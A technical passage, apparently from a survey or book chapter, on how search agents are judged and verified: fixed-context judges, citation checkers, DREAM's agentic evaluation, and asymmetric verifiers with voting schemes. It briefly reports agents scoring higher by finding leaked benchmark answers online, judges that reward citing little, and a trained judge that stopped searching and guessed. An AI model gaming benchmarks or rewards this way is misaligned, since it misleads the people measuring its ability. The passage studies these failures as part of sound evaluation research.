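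This kind of judge also can't tell how the agent got its answer. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which an agent had found benchmark material online, such as the reference answers or an earlier agent's solution. Agents-A1 found such material in 11.2% of its runs and answered 91.6% of those questions correctly. When the researchers blocked the material, Agents-A1's accuracy on the same questions fell to 46.5%, and its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. The overall scores of four other agents fell by 0.1 to 2.7 points.

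An agent may also remember the answer. With no access to the web, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions in Pang and colleagues' test. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 newer questions meant to prevent this. People with a search engine solved 30% of a sample from BrowseComp and 31% from LiveBrowseComp, so searching seems about equally hard on both. But when Pang and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on both, it scored 66.0% on BrowseComp and 41.1% on LiveBrowseComp. Memory probably explains much of that gap. Someone who only wants correct answers may not mind, but a BrowseComp score is then a poor measure of how well a model searches.

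### The fixed-context judge

Most questions have no stored answer, so the simplest alternative is to ask a language model whether the answer is good. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define the verdict of a fixed-context judge as a function of two inputs:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the answer under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include instructions, a rubric or source documents. A judge that compares x with a known answer also fits this formula, with the known answer included in C. In either case, the judge can't add anything to C before it gives its verdict.

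What C contains can matter more than which model does the judging. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

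Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on a dataset with a correct label for every item. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge scored far higher with the source than any judge did without it. Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho, and most of their theory's numerical predictions failed, but this difference is large and holds for all three judges.

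The judge can work from only the relevant parts of the source. Given the most relevant 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered its performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. Adding a reference answer can reduce the judge's precision, the share of the errors it reports that are real. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. There are many good ways to summarize an article, so the judge may have marked summaries as errors merely because they differed from the reference. A reference helped on questions with a single answer.

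A judge that lacks the necessary material can also make an agent's work worse if the agent follows its advice. In one test, the judge couldn't see the agent's instructions. The share of requirements that the agent met fell from 84% to 70% after it revised its work using the judge's feedback. When the researchers told it to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%.

If C contains no source, the judge has to rely on memory, which may be out of date. *AusClinBench* (2026) asked ten models about current Australian clinical policy. Without search, they gave 571 wrong answers. Of the 153 that the researchers could classify, two thirds stated an Australian rule that had since been replaced, and most of the rest gave another country's rule. With live web search, every model was between 84% and 95% accurate. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge with the same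 outdated knowledge would presumably approve an old rule and might reject the new one.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this if they all read the same text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested 300 claims with fixed evidence. A hearing with several roles produced no more correct verdicts than a simple vote. The hearing reached a firm verdict on 166 claims and was right on 78% of them, while a single judge reached a firm verdict on 203 and was right on 75%.

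### Checking only the cited pages

A citation checker obtains some of the missing evidence by opening the pages that an answer cites. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a language model splits a report into claims and collects the links for each. A program downloads the pages, and a small model shortens them to save money. The judge then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. This produces two scores:

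citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with at least one link

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a report makes 40 claims and links to sources for 10 of them, and those sources support 9. Its citation faithfulness is 90% (9 of 10), but its groundedness is 22.5% (9 of 40). A system judged on faithfulness alone can therefore score well by citing little. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which covers reports about sustainable finance, found that GPT-5.2's reports were only moderately good in analysis and presentation but scored relatively high on citation correctness, mainly because they had fewer references.

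A judge that opens the cited page can catch errors that look plausible in the report. One Chinese legal report in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) cited a real appeal judgment for the claim that the court had treated a family property arrangement as a gift contract. In the judgment, one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected it.

Checking takes more work as the number of claims and pages grows, and comparing a claim with a text can produce errors. In *EG-GRPO*, a language model and human annotators agreed in 91% of 67 cases on whether the retrieved evidence supported a claim. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 82% to 96%.

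Even a perfect citation checker only establishes that the cited page says what the answer claims. If a report says that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles and links to a garage that says the same, the citation is accurate but the advice is outdated, because many modern cars with synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) call treating citation support as truth the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy". A true claim can also fail the check because it links to the wrong page or has no link at all.

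Citation scores such as faithfulness also don't show whether the agent found the right sources. An agent in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) had a faithfulness score of 0.581 but cited only 39.6% of the papers it was supposed to find.

### What makes a judge agentic

To check a claim against anything beyond the cited pages, a judge has to look for evidence itself. You and colleagues define an agentic judge as a process that repeats three steps and then gives a verdict:

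aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

The state s starts with the answer and any context that came with it. As in the ReAct loop, π is the policy, a is an action and o is an observation. Ω carries out the action, and u adds the result to the state. After the last step T, the function g turns the state into a verdict. For the Opera House answer, the judge might open the cited page, record that it confirms 2007, look up the year Utzon died, record 2008, and approve the answer.

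At least one action has to obtain evidence, test a specific point, or reassess a judgment using what another check found, and the verdict has to use the result. A panel of five models meets this condition if each verifies a different claim, but not if each scores the whole answer and then they vote. A plan for checking an answer doesn't count unless something carries it out.

The policy doesn't have to be a language model. A program that always runs the same search and then prompts for a verdict meets the definition, and so does the citation checker, whose steps never vary. In a ReAct judge, a language model reads each observation before picking the next action. A script is easier to budget for and repeat, but it can't follow up on something unexpected. If the cited page gave two different listing dates, a ReAct judge could search for an official list, while a script would do so only if someone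 had planned for that case.

You et al. identify four ways judges decide when to call a tool. All but the last of the examples in the table are for judging search agents' answers.

| Way of deciding | What triggers the tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The type of case | Search for every date in the answer |
| Evidence-triggered | Too little support for a verdict | Search only if the judge isn't sure when Utzon died |
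| Observation-guided | The result of an earlier check | Look for an official list after finding two dates |
| Active probing | The need for evidence that doesn't exist yet | Run a program to see whether it works |

Observation-guided judging is the closest to ReAct. *SAGE* (2025) describes a judge of this type that searches, summarizes the results, reflects on what is missing and rewrites its query. It costs far less than human annotation but more than a judge that doesn't search.

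Evidence-triggered judging tries to avoid some of that cost. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let the judge rule from memory first and search only if it is unsure:

```
verdict, uncertainty = judge(question, answer)
if uncertainty <= limit_1:
    return verdict

evidence = top 3 search results for the question
verdict, uncertainty = judge(question, answer, evidence)
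if uncertainty <= limit_2:
    return verdict

return "cannot decide"
```

They measured uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gave to "true" and "false" when it gave its verdict. They then used answers with known labels to set both limits, to keep the share of the judge's verdicts that were wrong below a chosen level. With that level at 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without searching, while the smaller Qwen3-4B settled only 9%. On the harder Natural Questions dataset, Qwen3-8B could rule on 7% of answers from memory alone and 82% when it could also search.

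A judge that is wrong on up to one verdict in five is too unreliable for many purposes. When Badshah and colleagues lowered the permitted error rate to 5%, no judge ruled on more than 21% of the answers in any of their four datasets. Searching also made the judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

A search-and-judge evaluator can fail in the same ways as any search agent. It may look up the wrong claim, misread a page, or find the same page that misled the agent it is judging. The evidence it finds also changes over time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later, fewer than half of all the pages found appeared in both sets of results, although the error rates stayed within their limits.

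### DREAM's two phases

DREAM, which Ben Avraham and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division and Georgia Tech published in February 2026, evaluates long research reports. Its guiding principle, which they call capability parity, is that an evaluator should have abilities similar to those of the system it judges. If a judge can't find out that a deadline has moved, as the agent can, it will approve a report that gives the old date.

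In the first phase, an agent researches the question and writes checks for it without seeing any report. It can search the web and collections of research papers and code. It turns the facts a good report should contain into yes/no questions, which measure key-information coverage. To test a report's reasoning, the agent also writes open-ended questions, each with a plan for what to extract from the report, what to look up elsewhere and how to compare the two. DREAM adds four measures that are the same for every research question.

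In the second phase, DREAM gives each measure to the simplest evaluator that can handle it.

| Measure | Evaluator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Language model without tools | Applies a fixed rubric |
| Key-information coverage | Language model without tools | Answers the yes/no questions from the report |
| Reasoning quality | Agent with tools | Follows the plan and deducts points for gaps and unsupported steps |
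| Factuality | Scripted checks | Searches for evidence on the report's 30 most important claims |
| Citation integrity | Scripted checks | Checks whether claims have citations and whether the pages support them |
| Source authority | Scripted checks | Rates each cited website from 1 to 10 |

In this phase, only judging reasoning quality needs an agent. Judging coverage also requires research, but the agent has already done it, so a fixed-context judge can apply the same questions to any number of reports. This saves money when comparing several agents on the same task.

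The factuality check uses neutral searches. For the claim that inflation fell to 2%, it would search for "current inflation rate", because a query containing the figure might mostly find pages that agree with it. It then collects passages for and against the claim before giving it a label. The score is:

factuality = (supported + ½ × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

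The score excludes claims that the judge can't verify, so a report with 6 supported claims and 24 unverifiable ones would score 100%. Anyone who uses this score should also state how many claims it excludes.

Citation integrity combines A, the share of claims with a citation, and F, the degree to which the cited pages support them:

citation integrity = 2AF / (A + F)

If a report cites sources for 80% of its claims but F is only 15%, it scores about 25%. A system therefore can't make up for bad citations by adding more.

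### DREAM's controlled tests

Ben Avraham and colleagues first tested whether DREAM detects outdated information. They chose 20 fast-changing topics, such as ByteDance's deadline for selling TikTok's US operations. For each topic, an agent wrote one report with information from December 2025, one with only what was available before January 2025, and one with only what was available before January 2024. They compared DREAM with a fixed rubric from the benchmark DeepResearch Bench.

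| Information available up to | DREAM, coverage | Fixed rubric, comprehensiveness | Fixed rubric, insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 | 50.02 | 50.54 |
| January 2025 | 44.80 | 50.04 | 48.78 |
| January 2024 | 22.34 | 44.81 | 41.68 |

The fixed rubric's scores barely changed for reports that were about a year old. They fell by 5 to 9 points for the oldest reports, but nearly half of the drop in comprehensiveness came from a single report on Sudan's civil war that scored zero. The TikTok criteria show why the scores changed so little. The rubric checked whether a report gave the deadline and explained possible extensions, which an old report can do with an old date. DREAM's checklist checked for the new deadline of January 23, 2026.

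This result largely follows from the design, since an old report can't contain newer facts. The test doesn't establish that the checklist includes the most important facts, though human ratings give some support for that. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the yes/no questions an average of 0.92 for relevance, clarity and ease of verification, compared with 0.79 for questions from a language model without search. The checklist needs updating whenever the deadline passes or moves.

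Next, the researchers made ten pairs of reports on questions such as how a 10% price cut would affect next month's sales. Both reports in a pair used the same sources, but one contained deliberate flaws such as circular arguments and selective evidence. The flaws cut DREAM's reasoning score by about 40% on average and the fixed rubric's score by about 9%. Several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones under the rubric. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to spot than deliberate ones.

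For the third test, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. Every claim had a link to a page that supported it. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. The score from DeepResearch Bench's citation checker stayed at about 100%, even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the rise in false claims.

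The citation checker was bound to fail this test, because every false claim came with a supporting page. The test shows that the checker can accept false claims that have citations, but not how often this matters in real reports. Some of the false claims, such as a flat Earth and staged Moon landings, were also easy to refute, so DREAM might do much worse on a disputed business figure that only two websites mention.

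The scores of three open-source research agents are better evidence that, in practice, reports with better citation support are not always more accurate. Across three benchmarks, LangChain's agent had the highest citation integrity, 15.9 out of 100, but the lowest factuality, 44.6. Hugging Face's Smolagents had the highest factuality, 58.2, but a citation integrity of only 4.8, because it rarely cited anything. DREAM itself produced these factuality scores, and people checked the quality of its questions but not its verdicts on these reports.

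When the judge model changed, the ranking of the three agents stayed the same on every measure except writing quality. The scores could change a lot, however, so scores from different judge models are not comparable. Smolagents scored 9.4 for source authority with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 60.7 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The people who built DREAM also chose the topics, wrote the false claims and designed the flawed reports. The samples of 20, 10 and 15 are small, but most of the differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Ben Avraham and colleagues say that DREAM is slower and more expensive than a static judge, but not by how much. The factuality check alone has to write queries, collect evidence for each claim, collect evidence against it, and reach a verdict. If each step took one model call per claim, checking 30 claims would take 120 calls per report,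 plus the searches.

### Which judge to use

Combining judges often makes sense. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes ReportBench, a benchmark that checks cited claims against their sources and searches the web only for claims without a citation. This saves searches, but a false claim still passes if its cited source supports it. A builder can reduce that risk by also searching the web to check the few claims that matter most to the reader.

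A judge that searches isn't necessarily better than one that doesn't. You et al. found no consistent advantage for agentic judges, although their comparison mostly tested how well judges choose between two given responses. Searching is worthwhile when the verdict depends on something the judge can't settle from memory, the answer or the answer's sources.

| What you need to know | Judge to use | Evidence it sees | What it can miss | Cost |
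|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent gets more questions right, where each has one lasting answer | Match against a known answer | The stored answer | Leaked or remembered answers, weak evidence, mistakes in the stored answers | One short call per answer, but good questions are expensive to write |
| Whether an answer follows instructions or agrees with a document you have | Fixed-context judge | The answer and whatever you supply | Anything that only outside evidence would reveal, including recent changes | Usually one call, longer if you include the document |
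| Whether a report describes its sources accurately | Citation checker | The cited pages | False or outdated sources, uncited claims, missing information | Page downloads and about one call per claim |
| Whether claims are true and up to date | Search-and-judge evaluator | Pages it finds itself | Claims that the web can't settle, errors repeated across pages, its own bad searches | Several searches and calls per claim, with results that change over time |

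## Checking a candidate answer with a second search agent

A search agent can check another agent's answer with the same loop and tools, and only its instructions have to change. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) built such a verifier in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* to find out whether extra tool calls help more when used to find new answers or to check existing ones. Most of their tests used 100 random BrowseComp questions and three open models, GLM-4.5, Qwen3-2507, and K2 (an earlier model from the makers of Kimi K3). All three are far weaker than today's best agents.

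### From search agent to verifier

The search agent is a plain ReAct loop with one tool. Each call contains a query and a short statement of the search's goal. A second model reads the results, decides whether to open more pages, and returns the relevant information in an organized form. GLM-4.5 answered 19% of the questions correctly with K2 as this second model, but only 12% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, despite making about as many calls. Zeng and colleagues therefore used K2 for this role in all their other experiments.

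The verifier uses the same loop, tool and reader. It receives the question and a proposed answer, and its prompt gives it four steps:

1. List every condition that the question sets for a correct answer.
2. Search for evidence on whether the proposed answer meets each one.
3. Count a condition as met only if the search results explicitly support it.
4. Report the share of conditions that were met as a confidence score.

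confidence = conditions confirmed by search / all conditions in the question

The prompt also tells the model not to answer the question itself, and to take the conditions from the question, not from the proposed answer. A model that started from the answer could list facts that are true of it, confirm them all, and give it full marks even if it wasn't what the user asked for.

The answer to one BrowseComp question is a video game from 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book and in an Australian photographer's publication, the third inspired a legacy sequel, and the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. The question has five conditions, so a verifier that confirms four of them outputs a score of 0.8.

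The formula gives 0.8 whether the verifier found nothing about the Chinese dub or found that the game came out in 1994. The game may well be correct in the first case, but it is wrong in the second, however well it fits the other clues, so the score shouldn't be read as an 80% chance that the answer is right. A builder can distinguish the two cases by having the verifier report refuted conditions separately from unconfirmed ones.

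### Why checking can take fewer searches

The video game question gives the agent no name to search for, so it has to guess at series and test them. Once someone proposes a game, checking is easier, because each condition can be tested by searching for that title and one fact. Zeng and colleagues call this asymmetric verification and compare it to a Sudoku puzzle, which is much quicker to check than to solve. Some tasks are instead harder to check than to do. For example, writing a program can be fairly easy, but showing that it has no security holes may take a full audit.

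They counted the average number of tool calls for each job:

| Benchmark | GLM-4.5, solve | GLM-4.5, verify | K2, solve | K2, verify | Qwen3-2507, solve | Qwen3-2507, verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 32.4 | 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 48.3 | 9.0 | 38.2 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 7.9 |

GLM-4.5 made about four times as many calls to solve a BrowseComp question as to check an answer, but only 1.6 times as many on GAIA. K2 made almost the same number of calls for both tasks on GAIA. Many GAIA questions specify where to look, such as the one about enrollment in a particular clinical trial. A verifier confirming the enrollment number has to open the same record the first agent used to find it.

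These figures measure effort, not success, so a verifier that gives up after six searches looks efficient. They also cover checking only one answer. Checking eight candidates at 18 calls each takes 144 calls, about twice as many as one search takes. Verification therefore saves money compared with running more searches, but it adds to the cost for someone who would otherwise have run only one.

### Searching more, without a verifier

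Raising the limit on tool calls, the easiest way to try to make an agent search more, had little effect because the agents usually stopped before they reached the limit. When Zeng and colleagues raised Qwen3-2507's limit from 15 to 50, the model made only slightly more calls, and its accuracy sometimes fell.

Forced continuation, also called budget forcing, worked better. When the agent gives its answer, the program sends a message that allows it a certain number of further searches and encourages it to try another approach. In one run, the agent had to identify a 1990s cartoon in which a soap opera actor voiced a character with several heads. It answered "Animaniacs", received 15 more searches, and went back to look for the character.

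When GLM-4.5 was forced to continue once, its tool use more than doubled and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds. Further rounds eventually lowered accuracy, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to reason coherently over a very long run.

A single GLM-4.5 run was right 16% of the time in this test, but when the agent ran 32 times on each question, at least one run was right for 67% of the questions. The most common answer among the 32 was right for only 40.8%. So for about a quarter of the questions, the agent found the right answer in at least one run, but the most common answer was wrong. With K2, at least one of 16 runs was right for 34% of the questions, and the majority answer was right for 12%.

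A majority vote works when correct runs agree and wrong runs give different answers. On a hard question, only one or two runs may reach the right answer, while several reach the same tempting wrong one. More runs don't help much in that case, but a verifier might.

### What the verifier added

Starting from the majority answer of eight runs, Zeng and colleagues compared 24 more searches with checking the eight answers they already had.

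| Method | GLM-4.5 accuracy | Extra calls | K2 accuracy | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 8 runs | 35.7% | None | About 10% | None |
| Majority of 32 runs | 40.8% | About 560 | 15.2% | About 370 |
| 8 runs, checked by the verifier | 45% | About 100 | 18% | About 77 |

With 100 questions, a score of 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. GLM-4.5's three scores are consistent with 35, 40 and 44 correct answers out of 98, so the verifier's lead over the extra searches may be just four questions, which could easily be luck. The reduction in calls is more convincing, since both models did at least as well with the verifier while using about a fifth of the extra calls.

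The totals also suggest a smaller gap between searching and checking than the table of average calls does. The 24 runs averaged about 23 calls each (560 in total), compared with 75 in the table, and the eight checks averaged 12 or 13 (100 in total), compared with 18. The averages are lower partly because these runs had a limit of 50 calls and no forced continuation. By these figures, a search takes about twice as many calls as a check, rather than four times as many. A builder should measure both on their own agent before deciding how to divide a budget.

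Extra checking by the verifier can also raise accuracy. Forcing K2's verifier to continue after its first verdict raised accuracy to 20%. With GLM-4.5, the verifier checked each answer several times and the program chose the one with the highest average score, which raised accuracy to 42%.

Zeng and colleagues then combined all of these techniques in "Heavy" versions of the models. For GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp, the Heavy version used 32 runs, each with one forced continuation, and checked every answer four times. At 75 calls per search and 18 per check, that would be roughly 4,700 tool calls for one question.

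| Model | BrowseComp, one run | BrowseComp, Heavy | GAIA, one run | GAIA, Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 19.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-2507 | 8.0% | 29.0% | 44.7% | 53.4% |
| K2 | 11.0% | 24.0% | 50.0% | 58.3% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 27 points, but its results table lists a gain of 35 for GLM-4.5, probably because the two figures have different starting points. The table's figure is the gain over a single ordinary run (54 − 19 = 35), while the abstract's figure matches the gain over the score after one forced continuation (54 − 27 = 27). Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference, so this is an inference from the numbers.

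Both figures include gains that didn't come from the verifier. A majority vote over 32 runs had already reached 40.8% without forced continuation, so the verifier probably accounts for well under half of the 35-point gain. The whole gain is still far too large to be chance, even on 100 questions.

*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates the verifier's contribution more clearly. Its 8-billion-parameter agent scored 17.3% on 200 BrowseComp questions. The score rose to 23.7% when the agent could clear its context and start again after a failed run, and to 32.3% when it also checked its candidate answers. Checking therefore added 8.6 points, or about 17 questions.

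Stronger agents can gain too. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, the MiroMind team (2026) added two verifiers to an agent that scored 74.0% on BrowseComp. One works during the run, and the other reviews all the evidence at the end and sends the agent back if there are gaps. The score rose to 88.2%, but the team doesn't report how much of the gain came from the final review alone. Extra computation also brought diminishing returns. The system scored 85.9% with 16 times the basic amount of computation, and quadrupling that added 2.3 points.

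### Choosing among eight candidates

Once every answer has a confidence score, the program has to pick an answer. Suppose eight runs answer a question with five conditions, and the correct answer is B. The verifier checks each run's answer separately, so the same answer can get different scores.

| Run | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 |
| 3 | A | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.8 |
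| 5 | B | 0.8 |
| 6 | C | 1.0 |
| 7 | D | 0.4 |
| 8 | E | 0.0 |

Run 6 is the verifier's mistake. C meets only three of the conditions, but the verifier misread a page about something with a similar name and confirmed all five. There are three common ways to choose:

```
majority vote:  the answer that the most runs gave
best-of-K:      the answer with the highest single confidence score
weighted vote:  the answer whose confidence scores add up to the most
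```

| Answer | Runs | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B (correct) | 2 | 0.8 | **1.6** |
| C | 1 | **1.0** | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The majority vote picks A, which is popular but fits few of the conditions. Best-of-K picks C because of a single false acceptance. If the verifier had correctly given C 0.6, best-of-K would have picked B. With the actual scores, only the weighted vote picks B, because B's two good scores add up to more than C's one perfect score.

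The weighted vote can also fail when only one run finds the correct answer. If only one run had found B, its total would be 0.8, and five runs that gave A with a score of 0.4 each would beat it with 2.0. Best-of-K can recover an answer that a single run found, which matters when correct answers are as rare as they were for GLM-4.5 and K2.

Best-of-K also gets riskier as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each wrong answer has a 5% chance of getting full marks by mistake, independently of the others. With seven wrong answers, the chance that at least one gets full marks is 30%. With 31, it is 80%. Repeated checks reduce this risk, unless every check finds the same misleading page. If three more checks each gave C 0.6, its average would fall to 0.7 and B would win.

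Ties are a problem because five conditions allow only six different scores. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve the choice between long agent runs. But finer scores don't always separate the candidates. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues used that method to score 180 attempts at coding tasks, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

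A verifier can also score the candidates together. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes one that does this so that its scores better match how often answers are right. It improved best-of-64 accuracy on hard mathematics problems by up to 6%.

### When the verifier is the weak point

A good search agent can be a bad verifier. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43% on BrowseComp in Zeng and colleagues' own test, more than twice GLM-4.5's score, but they found it did not verify well. They therefore had GLM-4.5 check the answers from 16 Tongyi runs, and a weighted vote then reached 69%. They give no figures for Tongyi as a verifier. It may verify poorly because its makers trained it on a narrow set of instructions for answering questions, and checking an answer requires different ones. A builder should test a model's verdicts directly rather than infer their quality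 from its search score.

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* that an agent asked to verify a complete answer from the web part of GAIA tended to solve the task again and make the same errors. Their alternative, DeepVerifier, first summarizes the original agent's run and looks for signs of known failures, such as relying on a secondary source. It then writes up to three narrow questions, such as whether a certain page states a certain figure. A search agent answers them, and a judge rates the original answer from 1 to 4.

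The percentages that Wan and colleagues report correspond to these counts for 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong:

| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Correct answers rejected (of 48) | Correct verdicts (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| Agent that checks the whole answer | 20 | 3 | 65 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 68 |

The narrow questions caught ten more wrong answers than the whole-answer check, but they also led the judge to reject seven more correct ones, so the net gain was only three correct verdicts. Someone who will act on an accepted answer may prefer DeepVerifier because it accepts fewer wrong ones, but someone who has to run a new search after every rejection may not.

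Wrong rejections do more damage when the agent has to try again after each one. With DeepVerifier's feedback, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from about 52% to 60% on the full GAIA set after four rounds, then fell to about 59% after ten. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10%, then fell to 9%. In every round, the feedback fixed some wrong answers and made the agent abandon some correct ones, but the fixes soon became rare while the losses continued. Stopping after three or four rounds avoids some of these losses. It also helps to keep rejected answers and compare all the candidates at the end, as Zhu and colleagues do.

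### Questions with no cheap check

The benchmark xbench-DeepSearch includes a question about how many tokens of context OpenAI's codex-1 agent supported on a certain date. The answer is 192,000, but knowing this hardly helps the verifier, which has to find the same documentation as the first agent. On this benchmark, the majority answer from eight GLM-4.5 runs was right 67.6% of the time, and adding the verifier raised that to 68.0%. Zeng and colleagues left the verifier out when they tested the Heavy versions of their three main models on xbench-DeepSearch.

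Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that verification raised their agent's score on the same benchmark from 72.0% to 82.0%. Their agent can keep searching after a check and propose new answers, while Zeng and colleagues' verifier only chooses among existing answers. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from the extra searching. Checking an answer can be useful even when it takes as much work as the original search, but a builder should then compare it with simply running the search again.

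Long reports are harder still, because they rarely come with a list of conditions that only one answer can meet.

### Conditions the verifier never tests

A verifier can confirm every condition on its list and still approve a wrong answer if the list is incomplete. For example, if it overlooks the Chinese dub in the video game question, a game that meets only the other four conditions passes every check.

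Sun and colleagues try to prevent this in a verifier for agents that do computer tasks. One model writes the conditions for success from the task alone, without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't redefine the goal as something easier. A second model tests the list by trying to describe a wrong result that would meet every condition, which means that a condition is missing, or a correct result that would fail, which means that a condition is too strict. Other models then propose the checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program computes the verdict, and it never counts an unconfirmed condition as passed.

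They tested this on 36 coding tasks where some of five attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Their verifier ranked a successful attempt first in 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a score-based method that used the same model. However, they also gave credit when a successful attempt tied for first. Ties are more likely with their verifier's few broad verdicts than with fine-grained scores, so part of the lead may come from this rule. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to web search, although writing the conditions before seeing the answer would be easy to copy there.

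Even a complete list of conditions may fit more than one answer. Zhu and colleagues faced this problem when they generated training questions, since vague clues often describe several people or places. They had one model search for another answer that met every clue. If it found one, a second model added a clue to exclude it, and the search was repeated, for up to ten rounds. A verifier could also look for other answers by searching for the conditions without the candidate's name. If it finds one that meets them all, the conditions alone can't settle the question, and the verifier should report both answers.

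Training on the checked questions had a small effect on Zhu and colleagues' own agent, changing its scores by −0.4 to +2.3 points on four benchmarks. In a manual review of 100 finished questions from their full process, fewer than 10% had an answer that clearly didn't match the question.

### Training a verifier

The verifiers described so far mostly depend on prompts. Training one requires examples of good checks, which are easy to collect for questions with known answers. Wan and colleagues had DeepVerifier check 400 answers and kept only the runs in which it accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one, which produced 4,646 training examples. They mixed these with ordinary search data and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on both. After ten rounds of checking and retrying on GAIA, this model gained 5.5 points, compared with 2.6 for a model trained on the search data alone, a difference of about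 five of the 165 questions.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. Their 7-billion-parameter judge reads two long answers to a question, searches Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature, and picks the better answer. They needed training pairs with a known winner, so they had a language model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without. They counted the answer written with the document as the better one. This gave them more than 27,000 pairs without human labeling.

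The reward covers both the verdict and the choice of tools:

reward = V + 0.5 × V × T

V is 1 if the judge picked the right answer and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if it chose suitable tools and 0 otherwise. The judge gets a reward of 1.5 for a correct verdict with suitable tools, 1 for a correct verdict without them, and 0 for a wrong verdict. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching and guessed. When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong verdict, it searched far too much, because it could get rewards without judging well.

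The finished judge picked the right answer in 91.3% of test pairs. A judge of similar size that trained on the same pairs but couldn't search scored 68.0%, and the best large model tested, Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools, scored 63.2%. However, the test pairs were made in the same way as the training pairs, and the search tools cover the same kinds of sources that the questions came from. Searching the open web is harder. On two outside benchmarks, the judge averaged 78.5%, hardly more than the 78.1% of a judge that doesn't search, though that judge had about 15 times as much training data.

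### Verifiers as training rewards

The Tongyi team rewarded its agent for matching a stored answer, and Zhu and colleagues did the same even though their agent can verify by searching. One likely reason is the number of tool calls that searching requires. If a verifier makes 18 tool calls per answer, checking eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions takes 1.44 million calls, while comparing them with a stored answer takes none. A searching verifier is worth using mainly for questions that have no stored answer.

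Hu and colleagues avoided much of the extra computation by using their judge to prepare training data in advance. The judge compared existing pairs of responses, and they trained other models to prefer the ones it picked. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three question sets rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when a judge without search picked the responses. The searching judge's choices brought no improvement on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge most directly.

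Rewarding only the final answer also does little to teach an agent to verify, since it gets the same reward when its checks contribute nothing. To address this, the system in *Argus* (2026) writes one answer from the evidence before the verification stage and another from the evidence after it, and the reward depends on the contrast between them. In *OASES* (2026), a single model learns both to search and to evaluate its progress.

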